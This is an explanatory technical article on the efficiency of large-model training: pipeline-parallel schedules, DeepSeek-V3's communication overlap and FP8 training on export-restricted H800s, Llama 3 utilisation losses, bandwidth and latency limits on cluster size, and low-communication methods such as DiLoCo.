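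DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with 16 pipeline stages and its own schedule, DualPipe. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares DualPipe's idle time with that of 1F1B and ZB1P, the zero-bubble schedule that needs no extra memory. In the formulas, PP is the number of stages, F is the time for one forward pass through a stage, B is the time for a full backward pass, and W is the part of B spent on weight gradients. F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass that run together.

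With 16 stages, 64 micro-batches, F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and F&B = 3, for example, each GPU has 64 × 3 = 192 units of useful work per step. The bubble's share of the step is bubble / (192 + bubble).

| Schedule | Bubble formula | Bubble | Share of step | Copies of parameters | Activations stored (micro-batches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (PP − 1)(F + B) | 45 | 19.0% | 1 | 16 |
| ZB1P | (PP − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 | 7.2% | 1 | 16 |
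| DualPipe | (PP/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 14 | 6.8% | 2 | 17 |

By this measure, DualPipe saves only one unit out of 207 compared with ZB1P, or about half a percent. But the example leaves out communication, which DualPipe is mainly designed to overlap with computation. In DeepSeek-V3, sending tokens to experts on other servers and back took about as long as the computation itself. A GPU cannot use that time to work on the same micro-batch, because the experts cannot start until the tokens arrive. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another. It divides each pass into attention, sending tokens out, expert computation and collecting the results, so the GPU can compute for one micro-batch while the other's tokens are travelling. In the example, communication without any overlap would add roughly 192 units to the step, so hiding all of it would nearly halve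 the step time.

DualPipe feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, so it has to store every parameter twice. The first and last GPUs, for example, each hold both the first and last stages. DeepSeek considered the extra memory use acceptable because it spread the experts in each stage over 64 GPUs. If all 671 billion parameters were divided evenly over 16 stages and 64 GPUs per stage, a second copy would take about 1.3 GB per GPU in BF16. The true figure is higher because the attention layers are not split this way.

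The second copy of the parameters turned out to be unnecessary. In *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) noticed that the two halves of the pipeline mirror each other, with the first and last GPUs running the same stages on the same timetable. They kept one half and sent each micro-batch to the end of it and back, in a V shape as in ZB-V. Spread over 16 GPUs again, with half as many layers per stage, this version needs memory for one copy of the parameters and for the activations of 16.5 micro-batches. Its bubble is 15 units in the example, or 7.2% of the step. The design doubles the traffic between stages, but that traffic is small compared with the traffic between experts. DeepSeek has since added it to its published code as DualPipeV.

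Qi and colleagues also showed that much of the remaining bubble comes from pairing forward and backward passes. A model without expert parallelism doesn't need this pairing, and removing it turns the schedule into ZB-V, whose bubble can fall to zero.

### What Llama 3 405B still lost

A very large run may have fewer than the example's 64 micro-batches, because developers limit the number of tokens per training step, so adding GPUs leaves less work for each pipeline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the utilisation for three configurations of Llama 3 405B, a dense model, all with 16 stages and 16 million tokens per step.

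| GPUs | Tokens per text | Texts per pipeline | TFLOP/s per GPU | Model FLOP utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 32 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 16 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 16 | 380 | 38% |

With 16 micro-batches and 16 stages, plain 1F1B would have left the GPUs idle for 15/31 of the step, or 48%. Meta reduced this by interleaving the layers, so that each GPU held eight non-adjacent layers. Chu and colleagues report that idle time was 12% of computing time with 16 texts per pipeline and 5% with 32. That difference alone would lower the speed from 430 to about 403 TFLOP/s, which is almost the whole drop between the first two rows. Meta also returned to GPipe's order, which runs all forward passes first, because 1F1B saves little memory with so few micro-batches and GPipe's order overlaps more of the transfers between stages with computation.

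Eliminating the bubble would have raised utilisation only from 41% to about 45%. Even if an H100 can reach only 80–85% of its listed peak, most of the shortfall must have other causes.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs, which must exchange data four times per layer, and the arithmetic has to wait each time. In tests on about 2,000 GPUs, splitting the matrices over four GPUs instead of eight made training roughly 10% faster but took more memory per GPU.

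A pipeline also slows down when some stages have more work than others. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so the output layer, which scores every possible next token, is large and slows down the last stage. To balance the pipeline, Meta removed one layer each from the first and last stages, so the model has 126 layers instead of 128. In a scaled-down test, this raised speed by 6.5%. It also freed enough memory to stop recomputing activations, which brought the total gain to 17.5%.

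Meta split each 131,072-token sequence across 16 GPUs. Tokens could attend only to others from the same document, so GPUs with long documents had more work, and the slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest. Exchanging data between GPUs that shared a sequence held them up for 7.6% of the time, but about two thirds of that delay was spent waiting for the slowest GPU in the group.

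Training also lost time to failures, with 466 interruptions over 54 days, or about one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. One broken GPU can force the whole job to restart, and one slow GPU can delay thousands of others. Automatic recovery handled all but three of the interruptions without much human work, and the run spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If the utilisation figures cover only the time when training was running, 41% utilisation with 90% effective time works out to about 37% of peak over the whole period.

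### Schedules since 2025

Newer work confirms that uneven stages can undo much of a schedule's theoretical gain. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) measured interleaved schedules on eight GPUs and found bubbles of up to 30% with realistic stages, well above the ideal values. *A Flexible Programmable Pipeline Parallelism Framework for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) timed several schedules on models with a vocabulary of a million tokens, which makes the output layer especially heavy. Computing time hardly differed between the schedules, but the paper's own system, FlexPipe, was faster because its GPUs waited less. GPUs running Megatron-LM's schedule waited longest.

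Zero-bubble schedules can also need too much memory for very large models, because they hold activations for longer, which conflicts with recomputation. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) offers a version of its schedule with lower peak memory, but that version leaves GPUs idle for longer at the end of the step, and the paper recommends it only where memory is extremely scarce.

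Long texts make the bubble worse because, with a fixed number of tokens per step, they leave fewer micro-batches. If Meta had not split its 131,072-token texts, each pipeline would have received a single text per step, and the GPUs would have been idle, by the interleaving formula, for almost twice as long as they computed. *BSIPipe* (2026) addresses this by scheduling parts of a text separately. This works in a language model because earlier tokens don't depend on later ones, so the next stage can begin before the previous one has processed the whole text.

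## DeepSeek-V3: training on chips with restricted links

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Its peak speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic is the same as the H100's, but its NVLink carries 400 GB/s in total instead of 900. Its 64-bit arithmetic is also slower, according to Zhao and colleagues, but this hardly matters for language models.

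The H800's NVLink carries 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek got about 160 in practice. Each GPU also had its own InfiniBand card, which nominally carries 50 GB/s and reached about 40 in practice. A link inside a server was therefore only four times as fast as a link between servers, compared with nine times for the H100.

MoE layers make up 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers. Each has 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. A token uses eight of these experts, plus one shared by all tokens. In each MoE layer, the GPUs had to send tokens to their experts and collect the results, largely over the slow links between servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this communication took about as long as the computation.

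When NVIDIA's engineers tuned the same model on unrestricted H100s, they estimated that the exchange would take nearly half of each training step with standard software (*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*). The bottleneck in both cases was InfiniBand, which is equally fast on the two chips, so the export restriction was not the main cause of the delay.

### Fitting the traffic to the links

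The slower NVLink mattered most for tensor parallelism. When two GPUs share a 16-bit matrix product, the data transfer takes no longer than the arithmetic only if the split dimension exceeds about 4,400 on H100s or about 9,900 on H800s. DeepSeek-V3's token vectors have 7,168 entries, so a split along that dimension would not delay H100s but would leave H800s waiting for data.

DeepSeek therefore trained without tensor parallelism. This left more of each layer on every GPU, so the engineers had to save memory elsewhere. They recomputed some steps that took little compute during the backward pass and kept a running average of the parameters in the servers' CPU memory. They also stored the optimiser's two running averages in BF16 instead of 32-bit numbers, which saved 4 bytes per parameter, or about 2.7 TB in total. By contrast, NVIDIA's configuration for the H100 split each attention layer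 between two GPUs.

DeepSeek used both kinds of link for the expert traffic. A GPU sends each token's vector over InfiniBand once to each server that holds any of the token's experts. The receiving GPU then forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that need it. If the router picked experts at random, a token's eight experts would be on 5.3 servers on average, so forwarding alone would reduce the copies sent over InfiniBand from eight to 5.3.

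DeepSeek lowered this to at most four by changing the model. The router, the part that assigns tokens to experts, gives every expert a score for each token. It then adds up the two highest scores on each server, keeps the four servers with the highest sums, and picks the token's eight experts from those. Sometimes this excludes an expert that would otherwise have been in the top eight, which could make the model slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues write that they tested the restriction on smaller models first, but they give no figure for its effect on accuracy.

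NVLink can deliver 3.2 copies of a vector in the time InfiniBand delivers one. With each token's eight experts spread over four servers, NVLink had to deliver only two copies per server on average, so it was fast enough for the expert traffic even at its reduced speed. DeepSeek calculates that each token could have used up to 13 experts without increasing communication time.

A rough calculation shows why communication still took so long. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one copy of the vectors takes up 29 MB in FP8. Sending four copies at 40 GB/s takes 2.9 milliseconds, and returning the results in BF16 takes another 5.9 milliseconds. The backward pass repeats the exchange, for a total of about 18 milliseconds per layer. One layer's share of the arithmetic for that text is about 17 trillion FLOP, which takes 17 milliseconds at the BF16 peak.

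### Twenty multiprocessors for moving data

DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, overlaps this communication with computation to hide the time it takes. But the GPU has no separate circuit for forwarding data from InfiniBand to NVLink, so threads on its multiprocessors have to do it. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each H800's 132 multiprocessors for communication. Some groups of threads send data over InfiniBand, some forward it to NVLink and others receive it, and the number assigned to each task changes with the load. When the results come back, these threads also add up the experts' outputs.

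DeepSeek used custom instructions in these communication kernels, written in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. Programmers usually write GPU code in a higher-level language, and a compiler translates it into PTX on the way to machine code. Writing PTX directly gives more control over details such as how data passes through the cache. This mattered because the kernels shared a cache with the other 112 multiprocessors, which were computing at the same time. The custom instructions, together with automatic tuning of how much data to send at once, reduced the kernels' interference with that computation.

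Some accounts have overstated the effect of this work. *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from NSDPI, a policy institute at the University of Virginia, says such low-level programming brought the cluster to or near its maximum FLOP/s. DeepSeek itself reports utilisation of 38.9% of the BF16 peak.

The 20 multiprocessors are 15% of the chip, and their Tensor Cores sit idle while the multiprocessors move data. Across the cluster, this is equivalent to losing 310 of the 2,048 GPUs. NVIDIA's engineers measured the effect on H100s with DeepEP, the communication library DeepSeek later published. Reserving 20 multiprocessors made matrix products about 20% less efficient. Since matrix products take less than half of the time in this model, the loss over a whole step would be under 10%.

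Using 20 of each GPU's 132 multiprocessors for communication was worthwhile because it let communication overlap with computation. Suppose each takes one unit of time. Run one after the other, they take two units. If they overlap and all computation slows in proportion to the multiprocessors lost, they take 132/112 = 1.18 units, which is 1.7 times as fast. Training this model on H100s in eight-GPU servers would take up the same number of multiprocessors, so the export restriction is not responsible for this loss. DeepSeek has asked chipmakers to add a separate processor for communication.

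### Training in eight bits

DeepSeek ran most of the model's matrix products in FP8, which is difficult because the format has a narrow range. The version it used has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, with a largest value of 448 and a smallest positive value of 1/512. Training software therefore multiplies the numbers by a scaling factor before rounding them, so that the largest becomes 448.

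When a whole matrix shares one scaling factor, one unusually large entry can make the small ones less precise. Suppose the largest entry is 448 and another is 0.005. The nearest FP8 value to 0.005 is 3/512, or 0.00586, an error of 17%. If the small entry is instead scaled in a group whose largest entry is 0.05, the scaling factor is 8,960 and the small entry becomes 44.8. FP8 rounds this to 44, an error of less than 2%.

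DeepSeek gave a separate scaling factor to each group of 128 consecutive entries in a token's vector and to each block of 128 by 128 parameters. The factors for a token's vector add only about 3% to the data. The small groups turned out to be necessary, because a model with 16 billion parameters failed to train stably when DeepSeek used 128-by-128 blocks for the gradients of the activations as well.

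A second problem was that the H800's Tensor Cores keep only about 14 bits of precision when they sum FP8 products. In a test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 products, this produced errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernel therefore moves the partial sum to the general arithmetic units after every 128 products, multiplies it by the scaling factors and adds it to a 32-bit total. While one group of threads does this, another keeps the Tensor Cores running.

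The most sensitive parts, including attention, the router, the normalisation steps and the output layer, stayed in 16 or 32 bits. The optimiser also kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters.

To test the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion on about 0.9 trillion. Training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, differed by less than 0.25% between the two formats. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, found a similar difference of 0.29% with NVIDIA's version of the method, on a 16-billion-parameter model after 160 billion tokens. No one has published a BF16 run of the full DeepSeek-V3, so the evidence that FP8 did little harm at that size is indirect, but it is still fairly strong because the larger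 test model had about a third as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### From tokens per day to GPU-hours

Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens per day, at about 250 billion FLOP per token. The utilisation follows from these two figures:

- 272.8 billion tokens / 86,400 seconds / 2,048 GPUs = 1,542 tokens per second per GPU
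- 1,542 × 250 billion FLOP = 385 TFLOP/s per GPU
- 385 / 989 = 38.9% of the BF16 peak.

The last figure somewhat overstates the run's efficiency, because much of the arithmetic was in FP8, whose peak is twice as high. If four fifths of the FLOP were in FP8, for example, a perfectly efficient H800 would average about 1,650 TFLOP/s, and DeepSeek reached 23% of that.

Each training step covered 62.9 million tokens and took 19.9 seconds. For 14 seconds, the GPUs ran forward and backward passes together, with communication hidden behind computation. They were idle in the pipeline bubble for 2.1 seconds, or 10% of the step. Most of the remaining time went to passes at the beginning and end of the step that had no other pass to overlap with.

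At 272.8 billion tokens per day, training on a trillion tokens takes 3.67 days, or 180,000 GPU-hours on 2,048 GPUs. At that rate, the main training run of 14.8 trillion tokens would need 2.67 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reports a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for the main run, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions.

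The match is within 0.1%, which suggests that DeepSeek calculated its total from the steady speed rather than measuring it separately. The total leaves almost no room for time lost to failures. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier state of the model because training had gone wrong, but it gives no figure for downtime. If failures had taken up 10% of the time, as they may have at Meta, the main run would have occupied the cluster for 2.96 million GPU-hours.

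The stage for longer texts covered about 126 billion tokens and used five times as many GPU-hours per token as the main run, presumably because attention takes more computation in texts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

DeepSeek's speed compares well with others' results on the same generation of chips. NVIDIA's engineers reached 1,412 tokens per second per GPU with the same model on 1,024 unrestricted H100s, 8% less than DeepSeek on H800s. Zhang and colleagues reached 1,157 in FP8 on 256 GPUs, although with so few GPUs they had less memory to spare and had to recompute more. These comparisons suggest that, for this model, software quality mattered at least as much as the missing NVLink bandwidth, though they don't show what DeepSeek could have done with H100s.

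### What each measure was worth

DeepSeek never published a run with one of its measures switched off, so the effect of each measure has to be estimated from limits and from other teams' measurements.

| Measure | Type of gain | Upper limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE design | Operation-saving | Unknown | 1.6 to 9.8 times fewer FLOP per token than dense models |
| Overlapping communication | Hardware-use | 2 times faster | 1.4 to 1.6 times, before the loss of multiprocessors |
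| FP8 | Hardware-use | 2 times faster | 1.0 to 1.3 times |

The range for the MoE design depends on which dense model is used for comparison. Llama 405B needs 9.8 times as many FLOP per token as DeepSeek-V3, but Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, needs only 1.6 times as many. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9, Llama 73.3 and Qwen 71.6. Qwen, also a dense model, came within two points of Llama with a sixth of the FLOP per token. Much of the gap in FLOP per token between Llama and DeepSeek-V3 may therefore come from causes other than the MoE design, such as better data.

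Overlapping communication with computation can at most double the speed, because the two take equal time. NVIDIA's engineers found that, even with DeepEP, communication between experts took 30–40% of each step on H100s, and that overlapping reduced this to under 5%. If the computation took as long as before, steps became 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

The faster communication kernels also helped, because they left less communication time to hide. NVIDIA's library, which works on the same principle as DeepEP, sent tokens to experts on 64 H100s in 4.6 milliseconds, compared with 9.2 for the standard method.

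FP8 speeds up only part of the work. If matrix products take half the time in BF16 and FP8 makes them twice as fast, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.33 times for the whole run. Published measurements are mostly lower than that:

- *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025) reports speedups of 1.26 to 1.30 times for Mixtral 8x22B, an MoE model with larger experts, on 128 H100s.
- NVIDIA's engineers put the gain for large MoE models at 10–25%.
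- *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) gives a reduction in training time of 7–22% for dense Qwen2.5 models.
- Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of only 3% for a copy of DeepSeek-V3.

Conversions between formats explain much of the shortfall. In *FP8-Flow-MoE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) counted up to twelve conversions per MoE layer in the method DeepSeek described. When they tested the full model on 256 GPUs without overlap, NVIDIA's simpler FP8 method ranged from 3% faster to 4% slower than BF16, depending on how many GPUs shared the experts. Their own method, which needs only two conversions, was 6–16% faster.

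FP8 can also help indirectly, by saving memory. In NVIDIA's H100 configuration, overlapping needed extra buffers, which fit only because FP8 had halved the memory for activations. The factors in the table are therefore not independent, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate of the total. Overlap and FP8 together probably made each GPU between 1.4 and 2.1 times as productive. The saving in operations may have been much larger, but without overlap, DeepSeek would have lost a good part of it while GPUs waited for data.

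### What the 5.6 million dollars paid for

DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million is the 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Of this, $5.328 million is for the main run, $238,000 for training on longer texts and $10,000 for post-training. The figure covers only the cost of renting the GPUs for the final run, assuming everything worked the first time.

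The technical report's cost figure explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on model designs, algorithms and data. Some of these experiments were large. The FP8 test with 230 billion parameters required two training runs, one in each format. That model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which needs 155 billion FLOP per token, so at DeepSeek-V3's speed the two runs would have taken about 200,000 GPU-hours, or $400,000 at the same price. DeepSeek also generated post-training data with an internal version of its reasoning model, R1, and the 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training presumably exclude R1's development.

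The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying a cluster. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost of the network at about $4,390 per GPU. For 2,048 GPUs, that comes to about $9 million, which is more than the headline figure for the whole training run.

DeepSeek could draw on much more hardware than this cluster. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought 10,000 A100s in 2020, before the US restricted their export, according to NSDPI. (NSDPI also wrongly states that DeepSeek-V3 ran mainly on A100s. DeepSeek used H800s, and A100s have no FP8 circuits.) NSDPI describes reports that the company had 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation as unsubstantiated.

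The $5.576 million is still a reasonable estimate of the marginal cost of one training run, and it can be compared with the cost of other final runs if their GPU-hours are priced at the same rate. It is a poor guide to what a new company would have to spend to develop such a model. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand, so the size of the cluster was not purely a choice to save money.

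## How slow the links between chips can be

DeepSeek-V3's engineers hid most of the traffic between experts by having each GPU compute on one micro-batch while another's tokens were in transit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model's successor, describes a kernel that hides the traffic within a single layer, and derives the link speed this requires. On slower links, developers have to send less data or send it less often. In very large clusters, chips eventually have to wait for data even when the links are fast.

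### Processing experts in waves

An MoE layer has four stages: sending the tokens to their experts, two rounds of matrix products, and returning the results. If each stage runs as a separate kernel, the Tensor Cores sit idle while tokens and results are in transit, and the links sit idle during the matrix products.

DeepSeek fused all four stages into one kernel and divided the experts into small groups, or waves. The chip starts computing as soon as the tokens for the first wave have arrived, while those for the second are still being sent. After that, it computes one wave while receiving tokens for the next and returning finished results.

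In general inference, the fused kernel ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong unfused versions. In latency-sensitive work, such as generating text for reinforcement learning or serving fast agents, it was up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek tested the method on NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips, though the code it published is for NVIDIA GPUs.

Overlapping communication with computation can at most double speed, and the best result comes close to that. If perfect overlap explained the whole gain, communication would previously have taken 50–73% as long as computation in general inference, and almost as long as computation in the most extreme case. But some of the gain probably came from launching fewer kernels, which matters most when batches are small.

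The engineers also dropped DeepSeek-V3's limit of four servers per token, having found another way to divide the work that kept training efficient.

### How much bandwidth is enough

Let h be the number of entries in a token's vector and d the width of an expert's inner layer. Each expert has three matrices of h × d parameters, so one token takes 6hd FLOP. The vector travels to the expert in FP8, which takes h bytes, and the result returns in BF16, which takes 2h bytes. If C is the chip's peak FLOP/s and B the bandwidth of its link, the transfer takes no longer than the arithmetic when

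3h / B ≤ 6hd / C, or C / B ≤ 2d.

In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 FLOP per byte. Each GB/s of bandwidth can hide the communication for about 6.1 TFLOP/s of computation. Wider experts raise the limit, but a bigger batch doesn't, because the number of tokens cancels out, as does the length of the vector.

B must be the bandwidth in one direction. A GPU sends its own tokens and returns results for other GPUs' tokens, so it sends about 3h bytes for each use of an expert and receives the same amount.

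| Link | One-way bandwidth | C/B at BF16 peak | C/B at FP8 peak | Computation it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, NVLink | 450 GB/s | 2,198 | 4,398 | 2,765 TFLOP/s |
| H800, NVLink | 200 GB/s | 4,945 | 9,895 | 1,229 TFLOP/s |
| Either chip, InfiniBand | 50 GB/s | 19,780 | 39,580 | 307 TFLOP/s |

Over NVLink, the H100 meets the condition in both formats. The H800 meets it in BF16 but not in FP8, where its link can keep up with only 62% of the chip's peak speed. InfiniBand is too slow in either format. When the condition is not met, the overlap still works, but the link limits the speed, just as memory bandwidth does on the sloping part of the roofline.

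The formula assumes that the chip and the link both run at full speed, that every expert gets the same number of tokens, and that each use of an expert needs its own transfer. It covers only the forward pass and leaves out the time spent waiting for the first wave's tokens and returning the last wave's results.

Some of these assumptions make the requirement too strict. DeepSeek-V3 sent each server one copy of a vector for every two experts on average, which halves the traffic between servers and doubles the limit from 6,144 to 12,288. In training, the backward pass does twice the arithmetic for about the same traffic, which raises the average limit across both passes to 3d, or 9,216. Other simplifications make the requirement too lenient. For example, DeepSeek got only about 160 GB/s from the H800's NVLink, which puts the ratio at 6,181, just over the original limit of 6,144 even in BF16.

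DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this balance instead of adding bandwidth without limit. The advice suits models with experts as wide as DeepSeek's, while narrower experts would need faster links. DeepSeek also found that a kernel which keeps arithmetic, memory and network busy at once can hit the chip's power limit, which slows the chip down.

### Why ever larger clusters stop helping

Overlap works only while a chip has enough other work to do, which is harder to arrange as clusters grow. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a three-month training run could become before moving data slowed it down.

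A larger run needs more GPUs to finish in the same time, so each GPU gets a smaller piece of every matrix product. As the pieces shrink, the arithmetic falls faster than the amount of data each GPU has to move. Suppose a GPU multiplies a square block of weights by a group of tokens. Halving each side of the block quarters the arithmetic but only halves the results that the GPU has to exchange with others. Halving the number of tokens halves the arithmetic, but the GPU still has to read the whole block from memory.

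Larger batches would give each GPU more to do, but only up to a point. A batch provides an estimate of how to change the parameters, and once the estimate is precise, more tokens hardly improve it. McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the progress made in one step is roughly

maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size).

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch size raises this to two thirds, so the developer uses twice the computation per step for a third more progress.

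Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplest estimate assumes batches of 4 million tokens and a dense model with 100 layers. For servers of eight H100s connected by InfiniBand, the smallest efficient piece of work is multiplying a block about 26,400 weights wide by 591 tokens. Dividing the training into pieces of this size limits efficient runs to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By their formulas, a run of that size would train a model with about 13 trillion parameters on about 250 trillion tokens, using about 2.5 million GPUs.

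Beyond that point, more GPUs still make training faster, but each does less useful work. A second limit comes from latency, the minimum time that an operation takes however little data it involves. Each layer has to wait for the one before, and each training step for the previous step's parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds per matrix product, about half for starting and running it on the GPU and half for the network. They also use a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. The limit then follows:

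- 100 layers × 4 matrix products × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds per step
- three months / 3.6 milliseconds = 2.2 billion steps
- 2.2 billion steps × 4 million tokens = 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens
- 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens / 20 = 440 trillion parameters
- 6 × parameters × tokens = about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

No number of GPUs could do more in that time. Halving the latency would quadruple the limit, because training could fit in twice as many steps, and so use twice as many tokens and a model twice as large. Doubling the batch would also quadruple it.

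Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also ran a fuller simulation that searched for the best way to divide each run. In the table, a run counts as efficient if utilisation stays above 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

| Hardware | Largest efficient dense run |
|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 with NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
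| H100 with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The H100 reaches its limit slightly sooner than the older A100. Its servers do arithmetic 3.2 times as fast, but the network between them is only twice as fast. The simulation is optimistic in assuming that GPUs never fail.

### Bigger batches move the limits

The batch size is the assumption that matters most, and 4 million tokens now looks low. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens in 2024. Epoch AI's 2025 article *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses newer research by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. For a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, this gives 1.1 billion tokens per batch.

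That is 275 times the older assumption. Since both limits grow with the square of the batch size, they would rise about 75,000-fold, and the limit on efficient runs would exceed 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reached a similar figure, 3 × 10³³, in a variant of their simulation with faster-growing batches, but they considered it rather optimistic. The new estimate also extrapolates to over a hundred times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 trained on.

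If the estimated limit is even roughly right, developers will run out of money before they reach it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Hardware has also improved. NVIDIA's GB200 racks connect 72 GPUs by NVLink instead of eight, which is a step towards the table's fourth row.

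Larger batches also make it easier to train across distant sites, because the sites have longer to exchange data between steps. Epoch AI modelled a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 3.7 million GPUs, with ordinary data parallelism across 23 sites in the eastern United States. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, a 100-day run would allow 4.8 seconds per step.

Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 km of fibre joining the proposed sites. Sending the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model takes about 190 milliseconds, even at 6 million Gbit/s. That bandwidth is thirty times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centres. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site.

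The plan depends heavily on the batch size. With 63 million tokens per batch, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and the exchange between sites would take about four fifths as long as the computation. Epoch AI assumes that each site can run its GPUs at 30% utilisation, so the plan is not a test of the limits within a data centre.

### Exchanging parameters less often

Developers who can't buy such a network can change the training method so that sites exchange data less often. The best-known such method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed at Google DeepMind.

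As in data parallelism, each site trains its own copy of the model, called a replica, but it takes multiple ordinary training steps, the inner steps, without contacting the other sites. Each site then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The sites average these differences and use the result as if it were a gradient for a single outer step, which updates the shared parameters. All sites continue from these updated parameters.

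Suppose two replicas start with a parameter at 1.00, and after 100 inner steps it is 0.90 in one and 0.94 in the other. The parameter has fallen by an average of 0.08, so averaging the replicas would give 0.92. DiLoCo instead combines this average change with those from earlier outer steps, and moves the parameter further if they went in the same direction. This use of momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

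With H inner steps per outer step, the sites exchange data 1/H as often as in ordinary training. In the 2023 experiments, eight replicas did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. But the sites still sent all the parameters at once, so they needed either a fast link for a short time or a long pause in training.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

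- The sites exchange a few layers at a time, in turn. In a 24-layer model with three layers per exchange, this lowers the peak traffic eightfold.
- Training continues during the exchange, and each site merges the update when it arrives. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.
- The sites send the differences as 4-bit numbers, but add them up in 32 bits.

One experiment compared Streaming DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on a model with a billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo used two replicas, with 100 inner steps per exchange. It sent 11 TB between the sites, while data parallelism would have sent 4,418 TB, about 400 times as much. Both methods ended with a loss of 2.45, and Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly better on two of three tests and about two points worse on the third. In a simulation with a link of 1 Gbit/s, training took 1,097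 hours with data parallelism and 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo. With unlimited bandwidth, either would have taken 6.75 hours.

DiLoCo also has to store the shared parameters and the outer momentum, which increases the memory needed for parameters and optimiser state by two thirds. The streaming version can keep most of this extra data in the servers' ordinary memory, because each exchange involves only a few layers.

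### What infrequent exchange costs

The replicas' weights diverge between exchanges, so the final model can be worse than one from ordinary data-parallel training on the same number of tokens. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the difference with 30 inner steps per exchange. The table gives the change in loss relative to data parallelism, so positive numbers are worse.

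| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and mostly shrinks as models get larger. Loss falls slowly with compute, so even these small percentage increases in loss correspond to much larger percentage differences in compute. By the study's scaling law, ordinary training could use about a fifth less compute to match the loss of the 2.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight replicas. DiLoCo therefore needs more computation to reach the same loss but leaves the hardware idle less often, which is worthwhile only if slow links would otherwise waste more time than the extra computation takes.

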